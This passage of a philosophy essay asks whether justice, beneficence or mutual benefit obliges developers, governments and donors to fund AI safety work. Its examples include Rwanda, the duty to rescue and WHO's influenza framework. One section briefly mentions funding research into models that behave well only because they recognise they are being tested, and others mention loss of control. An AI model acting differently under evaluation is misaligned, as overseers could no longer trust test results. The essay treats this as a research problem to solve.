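Whether companies have such duties is less clear. The Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *How is Access To Medicines a Human Rights Issue?* holds that drug companies share responsibility for access to essential medicines, although states have the core duty. Allen Buchanan and Matthew DeCamp, whom Ngosso discusses, disagree, arguing that drug companies don't have to supply everyone who needs a drug, just as grocers don't have to make sure that nobody goes hungry. Their argument is a reasonable reply to a demand that AI developers give away all their useful research, but a poor one to a demand for safety, because developers create some of the danger, whereas grocers don't cause hunger.

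Anyone using the rights argument has to show that the danger threatens life or basic security and that the person's own government can't deal with it. Sharing the work must also not endanger anyone else. This condition would easily allow publishing a method for checking medical advice, but not instructions for getting around a model's safeguards.

### Duties without a shared state

Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake raise the main philosophical objection to claims like these. A state forces its citizens to pay taxes and obey its property laws. Nagel adds that it does this in their name and therefore owes them a justification for the resulting inequalities. Nobody governs the world in this way, so on his view it isn't an injustice that Americans have far more than Rwandans. He still thinks everyone has humanitarian duties, such as preventing starvation and murder.

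The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) treats Nagel's view as extreme because he denies that any claims of justice hold outside the state. Blake takes a more moderate view in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001). He argues that a concern with relative shares makes sense only among people who live under the same coercive government, but he accepts that people elsewhere have a claim to the conditions of a minimally autonomous life.

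Critics reply that there is plenty of coercion between countries. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point out that a country can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization, since it would lose access to markets. Arash Abizadeh points to the force that states use at their borders. Blanco Brotons, in *Coercion and the limits of justice*, doubts that coercion is the right criterion. *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, an essay on Blake's later book, defends equality as a worldwide principle.

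These replies may work for trade, but Cohen and Sabel's is harder to apply to AI, because no international body has as much power over Rwanda's use of AI as the World Trade Organization has over Rwanda's trade. It is safer to ask what would still be owed to others if Nagel and Blake were right.

The duty not to impose risk still applies in full across borders, because it doesn't depend on sharing a state. Someone who fires a gun across a border wrongs the person they hit, whatever that person's nationality. Hunt (2014), in *The Global Ethics of Helping and Harming*, argues that a state's duty not to harm other states is more immediate than its duty to aid them. Nagel might call the duty not to harm a humanitarian one and keep the word "justice" for fellow citizens. Here, justice means giving people what they have a claim to, so the duty counts as one of justice, though the developer owes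 the same amount under either name.

The argument that beneficiaries should pay is weaker. An investor who knowingly funds a reckless developer helps to impose the risk, so has the same duty. Someone who only benefits later would owe money under a wider principle of fair shares, which is harder to defend between strangers in different countries.

The inequality argument is weakened the most, since it now supports only a claim to a minimum. John Rawls, the most influential theorist of justice within a state, similarly thought that well-ordered societies must help "burdened" ones only until these can run decent institutions of their own, even if they are still fairly poor. By analogy, rich states might have to help Rwanda train people who can evaluate a safety report, but not keep paying until its institute matches London's. The rights argument also still holds, provided it is used to claim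 only a minimum.

### When the feared damage never comes

A developer that releases a powerful model without testing it gambles with other people's safety. If nothing goes wrong, the developer was lucky, much like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. It may still have wronged the people it put at risk, though they would have no complaint if only results counted.

Most people think the drunk driver did something wrong, and there is a practical reason to agree, since a duty that began only after an accident could not prevent it. But there has to be a threshold, because even driving a delivery van puts people at slight risk. The threshold should depend on how large the danger is and how much it would cost to reduce it.

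If the danger is above that threshold, the people exposed have a claim to precautions whether or not harm follows, but not to damages for an accident that never happened. They may still have lost money because of the risk, as when a hospital buys a back-up system because nobody has tested the model.

People often disagree about how large the danger is. In the dispute over gain-of-function research, as Selgelid recounts, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the chance that such research would cause a pandemic that killed at least two million people. Their estimate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory does the research. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the dispute, used the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's extra precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

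A duty of precaution applies even while estimates like these disagree. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who favour building artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's) to show that the risks are manageable. If that is right, a developer owes testing first, because nobody can tell what other precautions it owes until someone has done the tests.

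A developer's promise to pay for any damage can work as a substitute for precautions when the possible harms are limited. If a company's AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, for example, the bank can add up its losses and bill the company.

Liability works badly for very large harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and a $20 million programme of testing and repairs would remove the danger. The expected damage is $50 million, so the programme is worth paying for. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion. Its expected loss is only $5 million, so it saves $15 million on average by skipping the programme.

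Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the extreme version of this a "judgment-proof problem", because after some catastrophes there would be few parties, if any, to hold to account. He proposes that governments make developers pay in advance for cover against such disasters. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk, and the fee would depend on that estimate. Developers could lower their fees by making their models safer, and the fees would help pay for safety research.

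Some mistakes might also be impossible to undo. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts climate change, which allows some trial and error, with loss of control over AI, which people might never be able to reverse.

Precaution can also harm people, though. If testers spend a year looking for a danger that doesn't exist, patients wait a year longer for a useful model. It therefore makes sense to require precautions mainly against damage that money can't repair or that the developer couldn't afford to pay for, and to rely more on compensation for other damage.

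### The injustice already here

Some bioethicists think that focusing on extreme AI risks, such as human extinction, draws attention away from injustices that are already happening and people who need help now. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) cites a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. The paper also raises concerns about people whom the data leave out. By one 2018 estimate, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generated none. Meanwhile, technology companies with money at stake have taken a leading part in the debate about AI ethics.

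Jecker and colleagues consider several replies. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that neglecting the interests of future people would be short-sighted because they vastly outnumber those alive today. Jecker and colleagues answer a related argument by saying that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity are not wronged. Another reply is that extinction would be so terrible that even uncertain odds justify action. They respond that there is no good evidence for calculating the odds, and that nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections deserve a proportionate response too. They want people to take extreme AI risk seriously alongside these other problems.

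Their point about people who never exist is a useful check on claims of justice. But a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now, and they have a claim to protection no matter how many descendants they might have.

The article's point about evidence is now dated, because testers have since measured how far models get in attacking a simulated corporate network. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks over only the next five years. The experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with practical countermeasures in place. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, and worrying about that hardly distracts from present injustice.

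Crowding out is still a fair worry about budgets. Jecker and colleagues explain how the two concerns could compete, but not how much money has moved from one to the other. A shared fund could easily spend everything on testing for weapons risks and nothing on finding out whether a medical model gives worse advice in Kinyarwanda. The polluter-pays argument doesn't justify that, because a patient who gets a biased diagnosis has also been harmed by a risk she didn't agree to, and she is much easier to identify than the victims of a future catastrophe.

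### Checking a claim of justice

Anyone who receives a demand for money in the name of justice can ask these questions.

1. Who is supposed to pay, and what has that party done, gained or failed to do?
2. Whom would it wrong by not paying?
3. What exactly does it owe, and when will it have done enough?
4. What is the evidence for the danger or the shortage, and do people with nothing to gain accept it?
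5. Did the people at risk agree to it, and could they have refused?
6. Would the claim hold between people who live under different governments?
7. Has the claimants' own government done what it reasonably can?

For example, a hospital in Kigali wants to use a model that a company in California has built, tested and put on sale. If the company's tests found that the model gives dangerous advice and the company keeps quiet, it wrongs the patients who receive that advice. It owes the hospital the results needed to use the model safely, except details that would help attackers. The hospital has a strong claim to these results, which Rwanda's government can't easily get any other way, and the claim doesn't depend on the hospital and the company belonging to the same state.

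The claim against the US government is weaker. Someone would have to show, for example, that it prevented the company from sharing the results. A claim against rich states in general is weaker still, because their back-up duty begins only when the parties closer to the problem have failed.

The clearest sign that a claim of justice is weak is that nobody can name who was wronged. Someone who claims that "rich countries owe humanity safe AI," for example, hasn't identified which country wronged whom, or what payment would settle the debt. Naming a group, such as "patients of hospitals that use this model," is specific enough. If the claimant can't name even a group, the project may still deserve the money, but the donor would be giving help rather than paying a debt, and could reasonably decide to help someone else.

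## Beneficence: when paying for safety is help to others

A donor that owes no debt may still have a duty to help others. Most moral philosophers accept a general duty of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. Immanuel Kant held that everyone must help others according to their means, but thought nobody could say in the abstract how much help is enough. A few philosophers reject such a duty. Bernard Gert argued that morality forbids people to cause harm but only encourages them to help, except where their jobs give them a duty to do so.

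The general duty of beneficence lets givers choose whom to help. If a foundation in Toronto spends its whole budget on malaria nets, it doesn't wrong Rwanda by refusing to pay for an AI testing laboratory. The duty of easy rescue removes that choice when the giver could provide a great benefit with little sacrifice, and past donations don't excuse anyone from it. People who want help with AI safety therefore have a reason to describe that help as a rescue, whether or not it qualifies.

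### The child in the pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, they ought to do it. To illustrate this principle, he introduced the example of a passer-by who must wade into a pond to save a drowning child. He also defended a stronger version, on which people must keep giving until they would lose something of comparable moral importance by giving more.

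Singer was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Britain had given them £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable development costs of the Concorde supersonic airliner already exceeded £275 million. He argued that neither distance nor the number of other possible helpers weakens the duty. The passer-by must still save the child even if others around the pond are doing nothing. Singer also considered a donor who reasons that he need give only £5 because £5 from everyone in his position would be enough. That would be right if everyone else were giving £5, but they weren't. By the same reasoning, a rich government can't dismiss the Bridgetown summit's appeal for AI funding just because twenty other governments could answer it.

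Critics say that Singer asks too much, since there is always another child to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later suggested a public standard of around 10% of income. But Rulli and Millum (2014) point out in *Rescuing the duty to rescue* that even the narrower duty of easy rescue can become demanding, because there are so many opportunities for easy rescue. They also doubt that the duty covers only rescues that require a tiny sacrifice, since many people think a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that would save a child on the tracks.

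Rulli and Millum would not limit the duty to victims whom the rescuer can single out. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Oregon's public health insurance refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant, and the outrage helped bring about a reform. Rulli and Millum think such cases move people because the need is vivid, and that vividness is no reason to prefer one patient to another. They would limit the duty through institutions instead. A government has to be fair to everyone it serves, so it should put rescues first only when they cost little for the good they do. This doesn't settle what Britain owes a patient in Kigali, because they think institutions answer mainly to their own members. But if they are right about vividness, the patient's claim to rescue is just as strong when nobody in London knows who she is.

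### Why research is seldom a rescue

Pierson and Millum apply both duties to health research. They set two conditions for requiring a funder to support a project as a rescue. The project must be likely enough to bring some population a substantial benefit, and the funder must be able to provide that benefit at a relatively low cost. They think the first condition is easy to meet, since many populations have serious health problems. The second is harder because a funder may not know the cost in advance. A passer-by at a pond knows roughly what wading in will involve, but public officials once underestimated the cost of developing an HIV vaccine by tens of billions of dollars.

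Research also often fails or produces results that nobody uses, so the expected benefit to any one person is low. Pierson and Millum conclude that people usually have no right to benefits that only research could produce, and that funders hardly ever owe research to particular individuals as a matter of beneficence. This makes their first condition harder to meet than they suggest. The population must be in great need, and the particular project must also be likely to meet that need.

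Their exceptions are projects whose cost is known and insignificant next to the funder's research budget. For example, a funder might compare two standard treatments that doctors think work about equally well when many patients can afford only the cheaper one. Some research into how health systems work may also qualify.

Most other research falls under the general duty. Pierson and Millum think funders do best to choose the projects with the most social value, meaning expected benefit with extra weight given to people who are badly off. But the general duty rarely requires this, because it would do so only if a funder faced enough easy rescues to use up its whole budget. Governments have less freedom because they spend tax money and so must distribute it justly.

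Some critics replied that nobody can predict what research will achieve. Millum and Pierson (2019) concede in their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* that precise estimates are impossible, but they think rough comparisons are often good enough. For example, a study of health facilities in Rwanda will probably help patients in Rwanda more than patients in Peru.

### Three kinds of AI safety work

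Suppose a team wants $20 million to look for a way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A rich government could easily afford the grant, but the team may find nothing or need another $200 million, and nobody can identify people whom the first $20 million would probably save. Open-ended alignment research like this is in the same position as the HIV vaccine. Funding it may be an excellent way to fulfil the general duty, but a funder that chooses malaria nets instead does nobody wrong.

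A narrower study can be different. Suppose there are two filters for catching dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, and Rwandan hospitals can afford only the cheaper one. Two researchers might need a month to check whether it works as well as the other in Kinyarwanda. The cost would be small and known in advance, and the hospitals could act on the answer either way. This is much like comparing two standard treatments, and a large funder would need a good excuse for refusing to pay for it.

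Sharing an existing test comes close to an easy rescue when patients face a serious danger, the recipient can act on what it gets, and the owner loses little. Copying a file takes almost no effort, but Pierson and Millum count losses to third parties as well as to the giver, and a secret test set that leaks becomes less useful to every tester who relies on it. A company that sells tests would also lose income if its paying customers asked for the same favour, though it loses little by helping a hospital that could never have paid. Sharing does no good if the hospital has nobody who can run the test. In that case, it may be better for the owner to run the test on the hospital's model and send back the scores, which also keeps the questions secret.

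Telling others about a flaw already found comes closest to being required. Suppose a university team in Toronto discovers that a medical chatbot sometimes recommends an adult's dose for a child. The team didn't build the chatbot, so it doesn't have a developer's duties to the people at risk. But it has already done the work, sending a message takes almost no effort, and a hospital that receives it can stop using the chatbot for children that afternoon. Preferring to help in some other way this year wouldn't justify the team's staying silent.

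Medicine already recognises a similar duty. Psychiatrists must warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, and doctors must tell relatives or others about an infection or a genetic risk if those people can do something about it. Rulli and Millum note that this duty can override confidentiality, even though American doctors who break a confidence may face civil or criminal penalties. An AI tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may likewise have to make more than a trivial sacrifice to warn others. If children are getting the wrong dose, for example, a promise to the developer is a poor reason to stay silent.

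Warnings about AI models can be dangerous in a way that medical warnings usually aren't, because publicly explaining how to get around a model's safeguards helps attackers. In such cases, the tester should tell the developer first, and tell users only what they need to protect themselves. A hospital, for example, can decide to stop using a model without learning how to trigger the fault.

### Small chances of preventing enormous harm

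Open-ended research might still be a strong duty if the harm it could prevent is large enough. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the size of a harm by the change in its probability. The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence* (he is not the economist Scott Barrett), cites an estimate that about 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. A project that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would then save

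10¹⁴ × 1/10,000 = 10¹⁰ lives,

or ten billion, in expectation. Even a cut of one in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for giving weight to very long-term effects may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Most of those lives belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Barrett agrees with the bioethicists who say that such people are not wronged, and concludes that preventing extinction is mainly a matter of beneficence. Some philosophers think even beneficence doesn't require preventing extinction. Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Barrett finds this hard to believe, because it would mean being neutral between a world full of extremely happy people and a world with nobody in it.

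Others object to the multiplication, as Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author do in *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay for the think tank Rethink Priorities. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.) Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is wrong if the person doing it couldn't justify it to everyone else. Each person's claim has to be considered separately, so many people's very weak claims can't be added together to outweigh one person's strong claim. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes, but a contractualist would do it however many millions are watching.

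The essay's argument has three steps.

1. Sparing a few people grave harm comes before sparing any number of people tiny harms.
2. The same goes for risks: a large cut in a few people's risk of death comes before tiny cuts in the risks of many.
3. Bed nets cut some people's risk of death by far more than work against extinction cuts anyone's.

So, other things being equal, a donor should pay for the nets. To support the second step, the essay describes Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1% chance. A donor can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 prevents 200 × 0.01 = 2 deaths on average, while helping Amy prevents 0.5, so expected-value reasoning favours the 200. A contractualist would probably help Amy, because her claim is much stronger than that of any one of the others. The claims of future people are weaker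 still, since any one of them will almost certainly never be born.

The essay concedes that AI could be an exception if the risk to people alive today is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough. It adds that estimates of the risk differ enormously, and that people often assume an effort to prevent extinction would cut the risk by only 1 in 10,000.

Whether AI safety work qualifies may then depend on whether one considers a whole programme or a single grant. Suppose a bed net cuts a child's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, and a large research programme cuts everyone's by 1 in 10,000. The child's claim is ten times as strong as any one person's claim to the research, but eight billion people have that weaker claim. The essay allows many people with slightly weaker claims to outweigh one person with a stronger claim, but sets no exact cut-off, so this case could go either way. A single grant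 that cuts the risk by one in a billion gives each person a claim a million times weaker than the child's, and would surely lose. This is a problem for contractualists because large programmes are made up of small grants. The best reply is probably that a funder has to justify its whole programme, not each grant.

Expected-value reasoning also has a problem, because its verdict depends on whether a grant would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion or by nothing at all, and nobody can check which. A small chance of preventing a vast harm is a good reason to fund some alignment research, but it doesn't make any particular grant a rescue. By contrast, the dosing warning does well on both theories because it greatly reduces the risk to particular children who are alive now.

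### Whether beneficence is weaker than justice

Many political philosophers assume that justice comes first when people design institutions, and that beneficence is mostly a matter for individuals. Barrett finds the usual reasons for this view weak.

Allen Buchanan points out that governments may make people pay for very important collective goods, such as clean air or national defence, without first showing that anyone has a right to them. If payment were voluntary, too many people would free-ride. Barrett uses this point to answer those who say that only duties of justice are enforceable. The same reasoning applies to shared AI safety work, so a government could tax its residents to pay for it even if nobody had a right to it.

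Others say that justice is stricter because it requires a particular act for a particular person. Barrett, following Robert Goodin, answers that a strict duty can still be a minor one. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way a billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop and chat. You should stop, even though your friend could complain if you were late and the people the charities would help couldn't complain if you hurried on.

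Beneficence lets people choose when and whom to help, which is also a reason to involve institutions. People with this freedom tend to put off helping, and without coordination one person may get help twice while another gets none. A taxpayer-funded public body can avoid both problems.

Barrett seems right that the stakes should decide whether justice or beneficence comes first. The Rethink Priorities essay starts from a very different theory but also concludes that claims of justice don't always take priority. If Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, he should still save a stranger from an agonising death before he repairs it. A government therefore can't reject an AI safety project merely because nobody has proved that it owes a debt. But showing that beneficence can be as important as justice doesn't give the recipients any more power, and in the billionaire example the people with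 the most to lose can't complain.

### What happens when donors stop

Recipients of health aid have had this problem since 2025. In *USAID cuts*, the bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer cites an estimate that the programmes of USAID, the US government's aid agency, prevented more than 90 million deaths over two decades, and that cutting them may cause 14 million over five years. Britain, France and Germany have also cut aid. On 2 February 2025 Babagana Bukar Mohammed, a seven-year-old Nigerian boy with sickle cell disease, developed a fever. His mother took him to a nearby clinic, but it had closed because its American funders had ordered it to stop work. He died that night, though his condition was treatable.

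If the aid was only a kindness, the US government could say it was free to stop. Schaefer accepts that governments may put their own people first, but he still calls the cuts a moral failure for two reasons. The first, an argument from justice, is that rich countries gained part of their wealth through colonialism and exploitation. The second is that a dollar does far more good in a poor country than in a rich one.

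Barrett cites figures that show how strong the second reason is. Saving the life of someone in extreme poverty costs about $4,500, while the US government is willing to spend about $10 million to save one American, which could save about 2,200 people abroad. Even a government that valued one American as much as a hundred foreigners would do 22 times as much good by its own standards if it spent the money abroad. The United States also could not say that it had already done its share, since it gave 0.22% of national income in aid in 2024, compared with a UN target of 0.7%.

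So the cuts breached a duty even setting the history aside. A donor has discretion to move money from one clinic to a better one, but not to close clinics overnight when staff have a cheap treatment ready and the patients have nowhere else to go, because that is a failure of easy rescue. Patients who have come to rely on a donor may have a further claim. The 14 million deaths are a projection, but the conclusion would hold even if the true number were a tenth of that.

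But the breach gave patients no way to get their clinics back. Help with AI safety could end just as suddenly. If Britain paid for a testing laboratory in Kigali out of kindness, a new government could close it in a single budget, and hospitals would go on using models that nobody was checking. A country in Rwanda's position should ask first for help it can keep, such as a test it may copy or training for its staff. For anything that needs money every year, it should ask for a written promise with a long notice period, so that it has grounds for complaint if the donor leaves early.

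## Mutual benefit: when paying for safety serves the payers

Appealing to mutual benefit is an attractive way to raise money for shared AI safety work because a payer that gets back more than it spends has a reason to continue, whereas a donor can stop helping when a new government takes office.

1. A serious AI accident or misuse anywhere would harm many parties besides the one at fault.
2. Shared safety work makes such events less likely.
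3. So each party gains from the work, and does well to pay if its gain is larger than its contribution.

The weak point is the third step, because it leaves room for free-riding.

### When joining pays

What matters to a contributor is how much difference its own decision makes. It does better by joining if

value of the work to it if it joins − value of the work to it if it stays out > its contribution.

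Suppose ten developers face a 20% chance each year that one of their models causes an accident so bad that new rules and lost customers cost every developer $500 million. Each $10 million spent on a shared research programme cuts that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million to each developer. Here is how one developer fares, in millions of dollars.

| What happens | Its gain | Its payment | Net result |
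|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pay | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| The other nine pay and it doesn't | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Only it pays | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each developer is $5 million better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. But if all ten keep their money, each loses the chance to gain $40 million.

The developers could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all ten pay. A developer that refused would lose the whole $50 million gain, so joining would be worthwhile. But the threat to cancel isn't very believable, because if one developer refused, the other nine would still come out 45 − 10 = $35 million ahead by going on without it.

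Giving members something that outsiders can't get is more reliable. If members also receive early warnings about faults, worth $6 million a year to each, then each gains 5 + 6 = $11 million for a payment of $10 million. A developer with much more to lose may not need this encouragement. If an accident would cost it $1.5 billion, it would gain $15 million from its own contribution, so it would pay even if no one else did, as in Olson's privileged group.

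*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in saying that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. A company may win customers when a rival's model fails, and a government may not mind a cyberattack on an adversary. The first premise therefore holds best for accidents that would frighten customers and regulators everywhere, or that would spread across borders.

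### Fair play

A developer that saves $5 million by staying out has no self-interested reason to pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested a different reason in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from everyone who has benefited. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play, which in his version applies when the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits. If Hart and Rawls are right, the nine developers who pay have a legitimate complaint against the tenth, even though it never promised them anything.

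Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't put you in debt by giving you something you never asked for. They can't, for example, throw books into your house and then send a bill. Or suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, one day each, with music, news and funny stories. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day to entertain everyone else when your turn comes, even if you have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it.

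Rawls's requirement that people accept the benefits deals with some of these cases. A developer that downloads and uses a shared test suite has clearly accepted a benefit. But no developer can refuse a lower chance of an industry-wide accident, so a duty that depended on acceptance might not apply to the benefit that is easiest to enjoy for free.

Garrett Cullity, in *Moral Free Riding* (1995), denies that a duty to pay depends on having accepted the benefit. He thinks free-riding is wrong because free riders give themselves a privilege that they have no better claim to than anyone else. He agrees with Nozick that some unrequested benefits create no debt, but explains why differently. In his example, a man leaves his shoes outside overnight, and enterprising elves repair them and then bill him. On Cullity's account, a person should pay if the scheme leaves them better off even after paying,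 if a general practice of charging for such benefits wouldn't make nearly everyone worse off, and if they have no legitimate moral objection to the scheme. The elves' scheme fails the second test, since we would all be worse off if anyone could do us favours and demand payment. The scheme run by Nozick's neighbours may fail the first, because a whole day's work is a lot to ask in return for music.

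Cullity's account seems the better one for shared AI safety work. The tenth developer would be $40 million better off after paying, and charging companies for work that reduces a danger they all help create wouldn't make nearly everyone worse off. The tenth developer might still have a legitimate objection, for example if its competitors ran the programme and gave it no say.

A hospital in Kigali also gains when models become safer, but it could reasonably object to paying for the research. The developers created much of the danger, and people don't normally owe a share of the cost when someone stops endangering them. The principle of fair play is therefore mainly a reason for developers to pay, along with others who choose to use the shared tools. It also applies only once a scheme is running, so it gives no one a duty to start one.

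### What competing developers might share

Song and colleagues looked for *areas of mutual interest*, their term for safety research and information that competing developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. Such work gives little competitive edge, like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Candidates include some methods of verifying claims about AI, standards for managing risk, and some risk evaluations.

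The first example is a carefully defined risk threshold, a level of danger that calls for specific action. Developers might agree that a model which gives substantial help with cyberattacks poses an unacceptable risk. A developer gives up almost nothing by telling a rival where the threshold lies, but acting on it may be expensive, because a developer whose model crosses it may have to delay a release while its rivals go ahead. Employees of several leading developers contributed to the document, but only as individuals, so it doesn't commit their companies to sharing anything.

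*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI three years before the release of ChatGPT, warns that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. It names five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and these give a way to predict which kinds of cooperation will last. The example of the ten developers illustrates each condition.

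| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to do their part | Not specified |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | $40 million each |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't | $5 million |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by letting the others do the work | $5 million |
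| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | A 20% chance of losing $500 million each |

Trust wouldn't be enough here, because even a developer that was certain the other nine would pay would save money by staying out. Trust helps more when each developer is willing to pay if the others do, whether out of fairness or because an agreement makes each payment conditional on the others.

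Askell and colleagues assumed that being first to market is at least moderately valuable, though they admitted this might be wrong. If they are right, slowing down is much riskier than spending money. If its rivals don't do the same, a developer that delays a model by three months may lose customers for years, but one that pays into a research fund loses only its contribution. This makes shared research one of the easier ways for competitors to start cooperating, and it was one of four strategies the paper recommended. The others were correcting misconceptions about AI development, opening more of it to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

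### How flu vaccine makers pay for a public network

Global health has a working arrangement of this kind. Public laboratories around the world collect flu viruses and prepare versions that companies can use to make vaccines. Countries used to share their samples informally. In 2007 Indonesia's government withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because it thought the system was unfair (Hampton, 2023, *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*). Poorer countries gave away viruses and then struggled to get the vaccines that companies made from them.

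The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries are expected to send flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to the laboratory network, which had 152 laboratories in 2016. In return, manufacturers that use the network pay a yearly contribution, and those that receive virus samples sign contracts promising products or other help for the next flu pandemic.

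The countries that negotiated the framework set the contribution at half of the network's running costs. These were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the manufacturers together owe about $28 million a year. The drug industry itself proposed dividing the bill by sales, according to Hermann (2012), in *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use*. WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017) describes how this works. Each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly sales of flu products, and each band has a weight. The company then pays

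its weight ÷ the sum of all companies' weights × $28 million.

If there were only three companies, with weights of 1, 3 and 10, they would pay $2 million, $6 million and $20 million. If the largest then left the market, the other two would owe $7 million and $21 million. So each company's bill depends on the others' answers, and WHO can't send any bills until it has enough information from all of them. In 2015 it contacted 256 organisations, received 90 replies and identified 39 contributors.

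The contribution isn't legally binding, so if a company refuses to pay, WHO can do little except negotiate and threaten to embarrass it. Even so, WHO collected 96% of the money due for 2013 and 2014. The reviewers credited this partly to industry's role in designing the formula. Some makers of diagnostic tests complained that they had to pay every year although they rarely used the network. The reviewers answered, much as Hart or Rawls would have, that these companies' sales still benefited from past access.

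The sum is out of date. A survey for the review put the network's costs in 2016 at roughly $122 million, half of which would be $61 million. The survey was rough, since only 19 laboratories sent complete figures, but the 2010 estimate had left out items such as training and utilities. The rules allow the contribution to change with the costs, yet WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, its plan for 2024–2030, still uses the 2010 figure. Anyone who copies the arrangement should specify when and how to update the sum.

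The plan sets aside 10% of the money, about $2.8 million a year, for the office that runs the framework. Of the rest, 70% (about $17.6 million a year) pays for preparation, such as better laboratories in countries with weak ones, and 30% (about $7.6 million a year) goes into a reserve for the next flu pandemic.

The supply contracts, unlike the contribution, are binding. In the most common one, a vaccine maker promises to donate 8% of its pandemic output and to reserve another 2% for WHO at an affordable price, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *Comments on Article 10 of zero draft* (2023). No vaccine maker had offered to license its technology. WHO has more power here than over the contribution because, as a last resort, it can cut off a company's access to the virus samples. By 2016 it had made progress with two reluctant manufacturers through a series of steps that could end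 in this sanction.

After 15 years, the manufacturers have paid about $350 million and the framework has supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. There is some evidence that the spending has helped. During the 2009 flu pandemic, 21 of the countries that could have received vaccines through WHO didn't authorise them. By June 2021, 47 of the 48 countries then receiving money from the framework had authorised at least one COVID-19 vaccine. But COVID-19 was much deadlier, so regulators might have moved faster anyway.

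Nobody has yet tested the contracts in a pandemic. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), which presents the manufacturers' side, estimates that the contracts would provide about 700 million doses for low- and middle-income countries, which might not be enough. Governments might also stop companies from exporting the promised doses, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines when its own cases surged.

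The framework works as well as it does because it offers manufacturers something they want and can lose. The early warnings served the same purpose in the example of the ten developers. An AI levy modeled on the influenza framework would need to offer its payers a similar benefit.

### Why the wider bargain has stalled

After COVID-19, WHO's members tried to make a similar bargain for other diseases. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but put off its most disputed part, an annex on how countries will share pathogens and what they will get in return. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. They have already settled that, in a pandemic, manufacturers should donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

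Many poorer countries want companies to sign binding contracts before receiving any samples or genetic data. During COVID-19, these countries shared samples quickly but were the last to get vaccines. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, share their technology and license others to make the products. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that Pakistan's delegate at the September 2026 session rejected a system that relied on "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance".

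The European Union wants researchers to get data quickly, much of it through existing open databases. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the demand for contracts up front a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to work. The worry, as Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, is that full contractual duties from the earliest stage of research could slow the work, burden small companies and tempt users to get data elsewhere. Supporters of open data point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID-19 virus online and vaccine developers could start work almost immediately.

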